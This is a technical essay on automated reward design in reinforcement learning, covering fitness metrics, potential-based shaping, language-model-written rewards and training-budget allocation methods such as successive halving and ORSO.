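For the humanoid, the task description is to make it run as fast as possible, and F is the progress it makes toward a distant target at each step. F does not measure posture, stability or strain on the joints. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a metric may not fully match what people want, and they tested an alternative in which a person watches the policy and writes comments that replace the automatic summary of training. In this version, the language model wrote one reward per round instead of 16. The comments were deliberately colloquial so that people could give them without expertise.

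The first reward increased with forward speed and penalised energy use, joints at their limits and falling. The humanoid moved in forward squat jumps. The person asked for running instead, and the language model added terms for alternating legs, keeping the feet on the ground and an upright torso. The result looked like a duck walk, with alternating legs but a very low torso. The third reward penalised a low torso, and the humanoid hopped on one foot. The fourth added penalties for uneven use of the legs and for fast rotation, but dropped the penalty for a low torso. The person noticed and asked for the penalty to be restored, which gave the fifth and final reward.

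Some of the terms in these rewards could not have worked as labelled. The penalty for having both feet off the ground applies when two entries of the observation are zero. According to the observation code that Ma and colleagues print, those entries hold joint forces, so the term can't detect a jump. The term for alternating legs compares two joint positions at a single moment, which can't show whether the legs alternate. The person giving feedback did not need to find these mistakes, because their comments were about the movement itself.

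Ma and colleagues showed 20 people videos of the final humanoid and the one from Eureka's best reward, in random order, and asked which they preferred. The viewers were graduate and undergraduate students who had not worked on the research and whose familiarity with reinforcement learning varied widely. Fifteen preferred the final humanoid, which had been trained with written comments. Selection by F would have rejected it because it was 26% slower, with a forward velocity of 5.58 compared with 7.53.

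If the viewers had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Since all 20 watched the same two videos, the result is evidence about one pair of policies and gives little idea of how often F and human preference disagree. The votes also don't show why viewers preferred the slower gait. Ma and colleagues describe it as safer and more stable, which is plausible, but the viewers may have found it more natural.

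F picked the faster humanoid, which was the right choice according to the task description. The description therefore left out the same things as the metric, so a designer who checked F against the description alone would have found nothing wrong. Someone noticed the squat jumps only by watching the robot move.

### Why a metric can be easier to write than a reward

The best argument for moving the risk is that F only has to define the task, whereas a reward also has to teach it to a particular learner, and these aims can conflict. Brad Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, recommends that designers "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", which he presents as his version of long-standing textbook advice. In one of his examples, an agent has to reach a goal square on a grid as fast as possible. A reward of −1 per step makes the return equal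 to minus the travel time, which is what the designer wants to maximise. If the designer instead tries to help the agent by giving it a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal, it can collect more reward by stepping back and forth forever than by arriving.

Errors of this kind get into published work. Knox and his co-authors reviewed 19 papers on autonomous driving and reconstructed the full reward for 10 of them. For nine of those rewards, they could compare a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with a car that stays safely parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return. For example, if a reward gives 1 point for each step of progress and −1 for a crash, a car that makes four steps and then crashes gets 3, while a parked car gets 0.

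Knox lists a few ways to add hints to a reward safely, that is, without changing which policies count as best. One is to let an outer algorithm control the hints using an unshaped reward or fitness function. A reward search has this structure, because candidate rewards can contain any number of hints and the fitness metric F still ranks the resulting policies. If F measures travel time, a candidate that rewards stepping back and forth will score poorly. The hints are safe only in the sense that they don't change how F ranks policies, so the protection is only as good as F.

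Because no agent has to learn from F, the designer can write it in ways that would make a poor reward:

- F can be sparse. A score of 1 for success and 0 for failure is enough to separate finished policies, even where an agent could not learn from it.
- F can cover a whole episode. For the tasks in which a robot hand turns an object, F counts consecutive successes, so a policy has to keep reaching new orientations. A reward that paid for this would need the count so far as an input.
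- F can use measurements that the agent never gets, such as exact contact forces in a simulator. The kettle task's description mentions many small balls that stand in for water, so a metric could in principle count the balls in the bucket.
- F can include very large penalties. Some learning algorithms clip rewards to a fixed range, which could make a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision no larger than a bonus of 1 for arriving. Clipping during training does not affect F.

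The scale of F doesn't matter either. If a designer doubles every policy's final score or takes its logarithm (if all scores are positive), the policies stay in the same order and the search selects the same reward. But a similar change to the reward at each step of training could make learning much slower or change what the agent learns.

The distances between the values F gives to outcomes matter as well as their order, because a policy leads to different outcomes in different episodes and F usually averages over them. Knox gives an example in which a successful drive is worth 10, staying parked is worth 0 and a crash is worth −50. These values put the outcomes in the right order, but a policy that succeeds in 90% of drives and crashes in 10% averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. Driving and staying parked break even when one drive in six ends in a crash.

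A crash would have to score about −100,000 to move the break-even point to one crash in 10,000 drives. F can include that score, but the average is then hard to measure. A policy with a crash rate of exactly one in 10,000 would probably finish 100 test drives without a crash and average a perfect 10, but a single crash would bring its average down to about −990.

A designer can look for mistakes like these before training by writing down a few possible episodes, ranking them by hand and checking whether the formula gives the same order. Knox considers this the most powerful method he knows for rewards, and it also works for F. The kettle metric gives the same score to an upright kettle beside a bucket and a bucket full of water, so the check would reveal the gap in a minute or two. The designer should include some mixtures, such as nine good drives and one crash, since F has to rank those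 too. The check finds only the faults that someone thinks of, so it might have missed the squat-jumping humanoid.

### Tasks whose success is hard to define

The argument for moving the risk assumes that someone can recognise success more easily than they can teach it, and can also express it as a number. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) argue that designing a fitness metric is not necessarily simpler than designing the reward. Their agents race in the game Gran Turismo 7. For a car alone on the track, the goal of minimising lap time is easy to state. When other cars were present, the rewards became more complicated because they had to cover the subtleties of racing rules.

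Their example of a goal is to win races while showing good sportsmanship. Most people understand this goal and could recognise it in a recording. Finishing position is easy to measure, but a metric based on position alone would give the top score to a driver who won by forcing others off the track. Adding a term for collisions requires deciding who caused each one, and a driver can also be unsporting without touching anyone. The designer of the fitness metric F therefore faces much the same problem as the designer of a reward.

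Ma, Subramanian and colleagues raise another obstacle, the number of judgements a human expert would have to make. If F is the expert's opinion, a search with 80 candidates needs 80 judgements, or 800 if the expert scores ten checkpoints of each run. They therefore assume that F is unavailable during the search and use a model that can interpret video to compare the agents.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, make the same objection to Eureka. They argue that its search automates the improvement of rewards but shifts the effort to defining the metric, which can also be hard, depending on the task. Their system, LEARN-Opt, has a language model derive performance metrics from a description of the system and the objective, then uses those metrics to rank the candidate reward functions. They report results comparable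 to or better than Eureka's.

This saves the designer from writing F but doesn't remove the risk. LEARN-Opt still looks for the reward whose policy scores highest on F, so the consequences of optimizing F(A(R)) still apply. The specification is now the written description and the language model's interpretation of it. For the kettle task, a language model might produce a metric that counts the water in the bucket, or one that only checks the position of the spout. Someone would have to read the metric to find out, which is at least quicker than writing one.

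The objection is strongest when automated search is compared with manual reward design. A vague idea of success makes both a reward and a metric hard to write, but a designer who revises a reward by hand can judge the result without turning that idea into a number. They can watch a race and decide that the driving was unsporting. An automated search needs a number for every candidate reward. Ma and colleagues concede that Eureka requires a metric that people can define easily, and they give running with a stable gait as an example of something hard to specify mathematically.

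How much a search reduces the risk therefore depends on the task. For stacking blocks or balancing a pole, a short metric covers nearly everything the designer cares about. The difficult part is finding a reward the agent can learn from, and the search automates that. For sporting behaviour or a natural gait, the search still helps find such a reward, but most of the risk lies in defining success, which is left to the designer.

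### A worked example

A hypothetical case with three policies, each trained on a different candidate reward, shows how inaccurate a fitness metric can be before it selects the wrong policy. The designer wants to maximize distance minus harm.

| Policy | Distance (metres) | Harm | Intent: distance − harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

If F measures only distance, the search selects B, even though B fits the designer's intent least of the three. F gives harm no weight, so one extra metre outweighs three extra units of harm.

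Now let F be distance − w × harm, where w is a weight the designer must choose. A beats B if 10 − w is greater than 11 − 4w, so w must be above 1/3. A beats C if 10 − w is greater than 8 − 0.5w, so w must be below 4. The correct weight is 1, but any weight between 1/3 and 4 leads to the same choice. The advantage of using F only for ranking is that the designer can set the weight too low by a factor of three or too high by a factor of four without changing the result.

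Adding more candidates narrows the range of weights that select A. Suppose a fourth policy runs 10.5 metres with a harm of 1.8. A now wins only if w is above 0.625. A slightly lower weight selects the new policy, whose intent value of 8.7 is only 0.3 below A's, while B's is 2 below. When a search has many similar candidates, a slightly wrong weight will often select the wrong one, but usually one that is nearly as good.

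Measuring the harm badly is more serious than weighting it badly. Suppose that, for the original three policies, the harm term counts falls but misses strain on the joints, so that B's measured harm is 1.2 instead of 4. A then beats B only if w is above 5, but C beats A whenever w is above 4, so no weight selects A. A designer who noticed that B was a bad choice and kept raising the weight would end up with C and never find A, the best policy, because the error is in the measurement.

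### Constraints, several metrics and a withheld measure

Instead of choosing a weight, the designer can set a hard limit on harm, reject every policy above it and select the remaining policy with the longest distance. In the example, with harm measured correctly, a limit of at least 1 but below 4 selects A. A limit of at least 0.5 but below 1 selects C, and a limit below 0.5 rejects all three.

A constraint differs from a weight mainly in that distance can't compensate for harm above the limit. A policy that runs 30 metres with a harm of 15 has an intent value of 15 under the formula and should win, but a limit of 2 would rule it out. A constraint is therefore right only if the designer would reject that policy however far it ran, as most people would reject a car that sometimes hits pedestrians. For something like energy use, a weight is usually closer to what the designer means.

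Checking a constraint on rare events takes many test episodes. A policy that falls in 1% of episodes has about an 82% chance of completing 20 episodes without a fall. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the designer needs about 300 episodes without a failure. Running that many is easy in a simulator that runs thousands of copies at once but may be impossible on a real robot. A strict limit can also reject every candidate in an early round, so it helps to record how far each one exceeded the limit and base the next round on the one that exceeded it least.

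The designer can also report several metrics separately and decide later how to combine them. The search then discards a policy only if another does at least as well on every metric and better on at least one. In the example it discards none, because B runs furthest, C does the least harm, and A is between them on both. The designer still has to choose among the three, but can do so by comparing specific exchanges. Going from A to B gains 1 metre for 3 units of harm, and going from C to A gains 2 metres for half a unit. The ratios of metres to harm, 1/3 and 4, are the limits on the weight found above. Many people will find it easier to say whether they would accept each exchange than to name a weight in advance.

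Separate metrics become less useful as their number grows, because fewer policies can be ruled out as worse than another policy on every metric. Eureka also needs a single winner in each round to put in the next prompt. A practical compromise is to run the search on one combined score, store the separate measurements, and look at the alternatives to the winner at the end.

The remaining precaution is to withhold one measure from the selection and calculate it only for the winning policy. In Eureka's humanoid experiment, the judgments of the 20 viewers were such a measure. They had no influence on which reward the search selected, so the viewers' preference for the slower humanoid was independent evidence that F was incomplete. For the kettle, the withheld measure could be the amount of water in the bucket.

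Withholding a measure has a drawback, since F should normally include everything the designer knows to be important. It works best when two measures capture the same thing. For example, a designer could put falls in F, withhold the peak force on the joints, and treat a winner with few falls and very high forces as a warning. The withheld measure also has to stay out of the language model's prompt, because the model can write rewards to improve a number it is given, even if that number isn't used to choose the winner. Eureka's training summaries, for instance, include episode lengths as well as F.

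If the withheld measure exposes a problem, the designer will want to correct F and search again, and will probably add the measure to the new metric. If the designer instead rejects one winner after another until the measure looks acceptable, the measure gradually becomes part of the selection too. In both cases, the next search needs a new withheld measure.

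## Deciding which rewards the search may propose

A reward search can only choose among the rewards its proposer supplies. If two policies score about the same on F, the proposer and the learning setup determine which one the designer gets.

Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, trained a robot to follow a path through a building and scored it by the share of waypoints it reached. With one set of reward weights, the robot drove smoothly forward. With another set on the same four reward terms, it twirled, alternating between forward and reverse. Neither the metric nor any of the four terms measures turning. In buildings that the robot had not trained in, the smooth policy succeeded 98.7% of the time and the twirling policy 88.3%. They attribute the gap indirectly to the robot's laser scanner, which can't see behind it. With an all-round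 scanner, the two policies might have scored about the same.

### Weights on fixed terms

In the narrowest search spaces, the designer writes the terms of the reward and the search only sets their weights. Chiang and colleagues also taught the robot to reach a nearby goal, with a weighted sum of six terms. The best weights they found were −0.446 for each time step, −0.120 for a collision and 16.081 for reaching the goal. The other three terms covered the distance to the goal, the turning speed and the clearance from obstacles. The penalty for a collision was only about a quarter of the penalty for a time step, so it was presumably mainly the clearance term that kept the robot off the walls. For path following, by contrast, the weight on collisions was −34.158.

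A space like this covers any trade-off among its terms, but no reward in it can account for something that none of the terms measures. It also grows quickly, since ten possible values for each of six weights give a million combinations. Chiang and colleagues trained 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, over 12 days. An optimiser used the scores of finished agents to choose the next weights.

On the goal-reaching task, the final policy scored 0.90 on F during training, compared with 0.54 for a policy trained on a hand-tuned reward. In new buildings the gap was much smaller, at 89% against 86.5%. Some of the gain during training may come from the neural network, because Chiang and colleagues ran a second search over network sizes after fixing the reward. That search ranked policies by their total reward instead of by F, so any fault in the selected reward would have affected it too.

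The path-following search could also change part of its own metric. The numbers it tuned included the spacing of the waypoints and the radius within which a waypoint counts as reached, and F uses both in the formulas that Chiang and colleagues print. Such a search can raise its score by widening the radius without improving the driving. This one settled on 0.371 metres, which is hardly excessive, and Chiang and colleagues report that the robot followed paths well only after they added these numbers to the search. It is still safer to fix every number that F depends on before the search starts.

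Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to four simulated bodies, including a humanoid that has to run and another that has to stand up. The standard rewards for these tasks have three or four terms: progress, a penalty for using the motors, the force of impacts (absent for one of the bodies) and a bonus for staying alive. The search could change only the weights of these terms. F was the distance travelled or, for standing up, the height reached. For comparison, Faust and colleagues kept the standard reward and tuned the learning algorithm's hyperparameters instead.

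The experiments used PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience as well as from what the current policy is doing. With SAC, searching over weights beat tuning hyperparameters on all four tasks. The gains were fairly small on the simpler tasks but 489% on the running humanoid. With PPO, the weight search did better on two of the four tasks. A second figure for the humanoid, 64%, presumably refers to PPO.

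The two algorithms ended up with different rewards for the same humanoid and the same metric.

| Term | Weight with SAC | Weight with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.909 | 0.194 |
| Motor use | 0.991 | 0.491 |
| Impacts | 0.340 | 0.844 |
| Staying alive | 0.060 | 0.047 |

Relative to speed, impacts weigh almost 12 times as much in the PPO reward as in the SAC reward. Some of this difference could be chance, because each column shows only the best of up to 1,000 candidates, and quite different weights may have scored nearly as well. Even so, a designer who cared about impacts but had left them out of F would have got a very different weight on them depending on the learning algorithm.

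The experiment on standing up also qualifies the advice that F can be sparse. The real goal is a height of about 1.4 metres, which few agents reached. Many got stuck at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, where they had probably learned to sit up or rise to one knee. A metric of 1 for standing and 0 otherwise would have given almost all the agents the same score, so the optimiser would have had little to guide its next choice of weights. A sparse F works for selection only if the space contains rewards that sometimes lead to success and the search can find one of them.

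### Evolving the formula

Genetic programming lets the search change the terms as well as the weights. It treats a formula as a tree, with operations such as addition where the branches meet and variables or constants at the tips. It starts with a population of random formulas, scores each one, and builds the next generation by swapping branches between the better ones and replacing some branches at random.

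In Hungry-Thirsty, for example, the best reward that Singh and colleagues found is −0.05 + 0.04*n* when the agent is hungry, where *n* is 1 if the agent is not thirsty and 0 if it is. A search over weights can adjust the two constants. Genetic programming can also replace *n* with the agent's position, or multiply *n* by the position, even if the designer thought of neither option.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in the same world using PushGP, a system that evolves small programs. With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward beat the best reward from the earlier exhaustive search. Niekum attributes this to evolution being able to use any number, while the earlier search was limited to a grid of values. Adding the agent's two position coordinates as inputs made the search space much larger. The search with these added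 inputs lagged behind the two-input version until about the tenth generation, then overtook it and ended with a slightly better reward.

Food and water could be in any two of the four corners, which makes 12 arrangements, so a formula based on position could not encode where the food was. At most it could capture what the arrangements had in common, such as the importance of corners. Niekum also added two and then four variables that were random integers from 0 to 4. Progress slowed relatively little, which suggests that evolution can find formulas that ignore irrelevant inputs, at least in a world this small.

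Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, say that searching for a reward may be especially useful when the agent faces a range of environments, when its environment changes, or when its life is short. According to W. Langdon's notes in a bibliography of genetic programming, the improvement from searching was statistically significant but slight in a fixed world, and larger when the world changed or the agent had little time. The results for Sorg's fishing agents depended on time in a similar way.

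Niekum contrasts evolved rewards with shaping. An evolved reward defines a new problem, which should be easier to learn and have a solution similar to the original's, but the method does not guarantee this similarity.

### Rewards that keep the same optimal policies

Potential-based shaping provides the missing guarantee by restricting the space. The designer or the search picks a function Φ, called the potential, which assigns a number to every state. Nearness to the goal is a typical choice. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

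γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.

Take a path of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The extra reward on the second step is discounted by γ and on the third by γ², so the total extra is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

Multiplying out gives γΦ(s₁) once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the same happens with γ²Φ(s₂). Only the ends of the path remain:

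γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

On a path of n steps, the extra reward adds up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the episode ends at sₙ and the designer has set Φ to 0 in final states, the first term is zero. If the path never ends, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's expected return from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount, so the policies stay in the same order and the optimal ones remain optimal.

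For example, let γ be 0.9 and let the potentials along the path be 1, 2, 3 and, at the goal, 0. The extra rewards are 0.8, 0.7 and −3. Discounted, they are 0.8, 0.63 and −2.43, which add up to −1. An agent that goes from s₀ to s₁, back to s₀ and then on to the goal also gets −1 in total. The detour adds 0.8 − 0.99 = −0.19, so this agent, unlike Knox's agent on the grid, gains nothing by going back and forth.

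In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this and a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change that does not come from a potential may make a suboptimal policy look best, except multiplying the reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it. They trace some well-known shaping failures to rewards that do not come from a potential, and the reward for the circling bicycle is of this kind.

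A reward search can use the result by keeping the metric's own reward fixed and searching only for Φ. Each candidate then has the same optimal policies as the metric. A poor Φ can still slow learning or leave the agent with a bad policy when training stops, but no Φ can make it optimal to exploit the hints. This approach requires the metric to be a discounted sum of per-step rewards, so it doesn't work when the metric is a viewer's verdict on a whole episode.

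The restriction protects against errors that the search would introduce, but not against errors already in the metric F. If F counts only arrivals and crashes, driving on the shoulder is as good as keeping to the lane under every candidate reward in the space. A Φ that is higher in the lane might lead the learner to settle there, but the shoulder remains just as good under the reward. An unrestricted space could include a lasting penalty for leaving the lane, which would fix the fault, but the search would select for it only if it also improved the score on F.

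### Code written by a language model

A language model that writes rewards as programs, as in Eureka, has the most freedom. Its programs can include conditions and loops. If the designer allows it, they can also store information from earlier steps, for example to give a bonus only the first time the agent picks up a key. In practice, the rewards it proposes also depend on which variables the environment exposes and how well the prompt explains them.

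Rewards for training language models can have a similar structure. *EvoRS* (2026) represents a reward as a graph of small programs that score a response, linked in the order they run. At fixed intervals during training, it examines how the current graph has been scoring the policy's responses. If the graph needs changing, EvoRS proposes alternatives and compares their effects in what it calls matched replay. Unlike Eureka, which trains a new agent for each candidate, EvoRS keeps training one policy while its reward changes.

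In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined what goes wrong when a language model writes the reward. Most of their tasks come from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only the squares near it. In DoorKey-8×8, for instance, the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The environment gives a reward only for finishing. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote additional rewards, and the researchers used PPO to train the agents for 3,000 episodes on each of ten seeds.

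In the revised condition, Haiku could change its reward up to three times. Before each change, an agent trained on the current reward for 500 episodes, and Haiku received the code, the results and an automatic diagnosis. The table shows the percentage of the last 100 training episodes that succeeded.

| Task | Environment's own reward | First reward from Haiku | Revised reward | Hand-written reward |
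|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

On the last two tasks, agents did best without any additional reward, which is another reason to train on the metric first.

Wang and colleagues found two common faults in the first rewards. One is reward flooding, where small rewards on every step add up until they outweigh the reward for finishing. One program for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 for each step forward, so 50 steps in any direction added up to 1 point. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. A reward like this cannot come from a potential, because an agent can return to where it started with a net gain. The other common fault is misunderstanding the environment, for example confusing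 the numbers that stand for actions. Less often, the bonuses were too small to have any effect.

The diagnosis uses simple thresholds. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the next prompt includes a warning about reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it includes a warning that the bonuses may be too weak. In one search, the first program gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps gave as much reward as opening the door. Haiku replaced the reward for holding the key with one for progress across the grid, and success in the short runs rose from 29% to 67%. After two more revisions and a full training run, the success rate was 99%.

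More training doesn't explain most of the improvement on DoorKey-8×8. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on the first reward for as many episodes as the whole revision process used, the agents succeeded 57.9% of the time. On KeyCorridor, the extra training raised the success rate to 54.8%, so it may explain a good part of the gain there.

To see which part of the feedback mattered, they removed the warnings and then also the general list of common mistakes that accompanied them.

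| What Haiku saw when revising | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Results and list of common mistakes | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Results, list and specific warnings | 97.6 | 86.7 |

The list, which is the same for every reward, accounts for most of the difference on both tasks. The specific warnings may add something, but with ten seeds the remaining differences are too noisy to tell.

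If a fixed list provides most of the benefit, it could go into the first prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this with three language models, giving each one the list and full documentation of the environment from the start. None of the programs they evaluated misused the environment's variables or action numbers, so the earlier misuse had come largely from the short prompt. The first rewards were also much better, reaching 79.2% on DoorKey-8×8 with Haiku, 91.1% with Claude Opus 5 and 99.5% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Revision raised the average in five of the six combinations of model and task and lowered it in the sixth, but none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

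More information about the environment did not always help. Success on KeyCorridor rose from 55.2% to 86.8% without a variable that described events in words, such as a door opening. Haiku may have been writing rewards that were too specific when it had this variable. The comparison used only five seeds and newly written rewards, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Diagnosis may not be better than selection either. Wang and colleagues had Haiku write two rewards, kept the one whose agent did better, asked for two revisions based only on the results and again chose the best. With the same number of Haiku calls and training episodes as the diagnostic method, this small reward search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the diagnostic method. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the results don't suggest that the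 warnings make selection unnecessary.

Both approaches depend on the reward being what limits the agent's performance. To check this, Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five generated rewards and five seeds. The choice of reward explained about 96% of the variation in success on DoorKey-8×8, but only about 7% of the variation in reward on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Both figures have large uncertainty.

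Hopper also exposed a fault in the diagnosis. The task has no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero and the warning about reward hacking appeared in every round. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. A diagnosis based on whether the agent's return was rising or falling stopped the false warnings but did not produce a better policy. Agents trained on Hopper's standard reward for 1,600 episodes reached a return of 882, compared with 525 for the original revision method with the same total number of episodes.

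## Dividing training time among the candidates

Most of the time in a reward search goes to training policies on the candidates, which can take hours even in a fast simulator. Changing how the candidates are divided into rounds saves little. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, Eureka had 80 candidates for each of ten Meta-World tasks. Starting with a round of 40 and finishing with rounds of five gave about the same results as the reverse order or equal rounds. With only 16 candidates, a single round did worst on three of the still-unsolved tasks, so some feedback between rounds is worth keeping. Larger savings have to come from training some candidates for less time, or not at all.

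### Two learning curves that cross

A short run can rank the candidates wrongly. In the following invented example, reward P gives many hints and reward Q gives few. The numbers are each policy's score on the fitness metric F as training proceeds.

| Share of full training | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with P | 40 | 50 | 55 | 58 | 60 |
| Score with Q | 10 | 30 | 60 | 75 | 85 |
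| Reward selected at this cut-off | P | P | Q | Q | Q |

If the designer stops both runs at 40%, they will select P, which ends 25 points below Q. They would not notice the loss, because only P goes on to full training and nobody sees Q reach 85.

A cut-off at 40% is in effect a second fitness metric, because the search returns the best reward by F only among those with good early scores, and early scores favour rewards that agents learn from quickly. Sometimes the designer wants that. Singh and colleagues count fitness over the agent's whole life, and by that standard P is slightly better than Q, with an average of 52.6 across the five points compared with 52.0.

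*The RL Perceptron* (2023) gives a reason to expect crossings like this one. In its simplified mathematical model, a learner makes 13 decisions per episode and receives a reward if at least *n* of them are correct. Lowering *n* makes learning start faster, because an untrained learner earns the reward more often. It also lowers the final accuracy, because the learner is then rewarded for episodes that contain wrong decisions.

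### Dropping the weaker half

Successive halving, which *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a classical approach, uses several cut-offs instead of one. It trains all the candidates briefly, drops the worse half, doubles the training allowed for the rest and repeats. Suppose 16 candidates train for an eighth of a full run, the best eight continue to a quarter, the best four to a half and the best two to the end. This takes the equivalent of 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 full runs instead of 16. Q can survive the first cut-off without beating P, but it must be among the best eight, which is unlikely if most of the others resemble P.

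Successive halving works better when the candidates' learning curves rarely cross. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves from supervised learning, compares two groups of learners. Successive halving almost always chose the best learner or the runner-up in the group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less reliably in the group whose curves crossed often. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) applied the method to reinforcement learning, though the candidates were ways of weighting the training data, not rewards. Halving used about half the training needed to try every candidate, and it matched or beat the reference method on most tasks but missed the best candidate on one.

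A language model can also decide when to stop a training run. In *LLMZero* (2026), which searches over training strategies with the reward fixed, every 15 minutes a language model compares each run with the best completed run and judges whether it is likely to catch up. It stopped 62.1% of runs early and saved an estimated 40–60% of the computation. These figures don't show whether any of the stopped runs would have become the best.

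### ORSO

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, avoid fixed cut-offs by deciding repeatedly which candidate to train next. GPT-4 writes a batch of rewards, and each reward gets its own untrained policy. The search then repeats three steps:

1. A selection rule picks one of the candidates.
2. PPO trains that candidate's policy on its own reward for a short segment, typically a hundredth of a full run.
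3. ORSO scores the policy on F, which Zhang and colleagues call the task reward, and updates the records that the selection rule uses.

ORSO starts a new batch of candidates when one completes a full run or when all of them fall too far behind an earlier winner. The language model develops half of the new batch from the best reward so far and writes the other half from scratch. When the budget runs out, ORSO returns the reward and policy with the highest score on F.

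The selection rules come from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has a limited number of plays on several slot machines with unknown payouts. Trying every machine wastes plays on bad ones, but a gambler who settles on one too early may miss a better one. A simple rule, explore-then-commit, gives each candidate five segments of training and then gives all the remaining segments to the one with the best average. If a segment is a hundredth of a full training run, the other candidates stop at 5% of full training.

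Zhang and colleagues got the best results on average with D³RB, a rule from earlier work by Dann and colleagues. It uses regret, which is the gap between a policy's score and the best possible score, added up over the segments. For each candidate, D³RB stores n, the number of segments the candidate has trained for, and d, an estimate of how quickly its regret accumulates. It always trains the candidate with the lowest d√n. All candidates start with the same d, so at first they take turns.

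After each segment, D³RB compares the average score of the candidate it just trained with the best candidate's. If the score is lower by more than d and the noise in the scores can explain, D³RB doubles that candidate's d. A candidate whose d is twice as large gets about a quarter as many segments, because the allocation depends on the square root of the number of segments. Weak candidates therefore get less and less training but can still recover.

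Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, also derive that a candidate's share of training is proportional to 1/d². In practice, training may be only weakly concentrated on the best candidate. When they used D³RB to choose among three neural networks for playing Atari games, the best network got 58% of the training on Pong but only 41% on Ms. Pac-Man, where another got 40%.

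### What the guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on regret that assumes one candidate dominates. After any given number of segments, its total score must be at least as high as any other candidate's after the same number, and its average score must keep rising. If the noise in the scores also stays within stated limits, then with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate i satisfies

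regret of i ≤ 6d\*√(n\* + 1) + 5c√((n\* + 1) ln(K ln T / δ)).

Here n\* is the number of segments the dominant candidate has received, and d\* is its regret divided by √n\* (or a small fixed minimum, if that is larger). K is the number of candidates, T is the total number of segments and c is a constant. Since d\*√n\* is normally the dominant candidate's regret, the bound means that no candidate's regret can exceed about six times the dominant candidate's, plus an allowance for noise.

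This may not be the guarantee a designer wants, as the example with P and Q shows. P's total is ahead at every point in the table, finishing at 263 compared with 260, and its average keeps rising. At those five points, the assumption holds with P as the dominant candidate, so the bound compares the search with training on P, even though Q has the better final policy. D³RB also compares candidates by averages that include their early scores, so Q would look slightly worse than P even after a full run of each.

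With more training, Q's total would overtake P's, so neither would dominate throughout. A more general bound, which Afshar and Pacchiano take from Dann and colleagues, still applies. It limits total regret to the order of dK√T + d²√(KT), where d is now the lowest of the candidates' peak regret coefficients. A slow start can raise a candidate's peak, and later improvement doesn't lower it. The search may still find Q, but the bound doesn't guarantee Q enough training for its advantage to appear.

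Afshar and Pacchiano compared several rules for choosing among five learning rates for PPO. UCB picks the candidate with the highest average performance plus a bonus for having been tried less often. It led early on, then levelled off because it kept choosing a learning rate that had been best only at the start. D³RB adapted better and finished ahead, although each curve averages only three seeds.

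### ORSO's results

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six Isaac Gym tasks with batches of 4, 8 or 16 rewards and budgets equal to 5, 10 or 15 full training runs. They compared it with a naive strategy that trains each candidate to the end, as Eureka does. At the largest budget, ORSO's average score was 56% higher. It also beat the human-designed rewards on average with budgets of 10 and 15 runs.

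Even the largest budget is small for Eureka, whose searches use up to 80 runs. With 15 runs and batches of 16, the naive strategy can't finish its first round. The comparison therefore favours ORSO when computation is scarce, but provides little evidence about a search with enough computation for five full rounds. ORSO also tests each program briefly with a random policy and discards any that crash or return infinite values, while some of the naive batches contained many invalid rewards. Part of the 56% may come from this test and from the newly written half of each batch.

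The saving of up to eightfold is an estimate based on how long one PPO iteration takes. ORSO on one graphics processor matched the human rewards in about the time the naive strategy needed on up to eight. In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues claim only that ORSO more than halves the time and computation needed.

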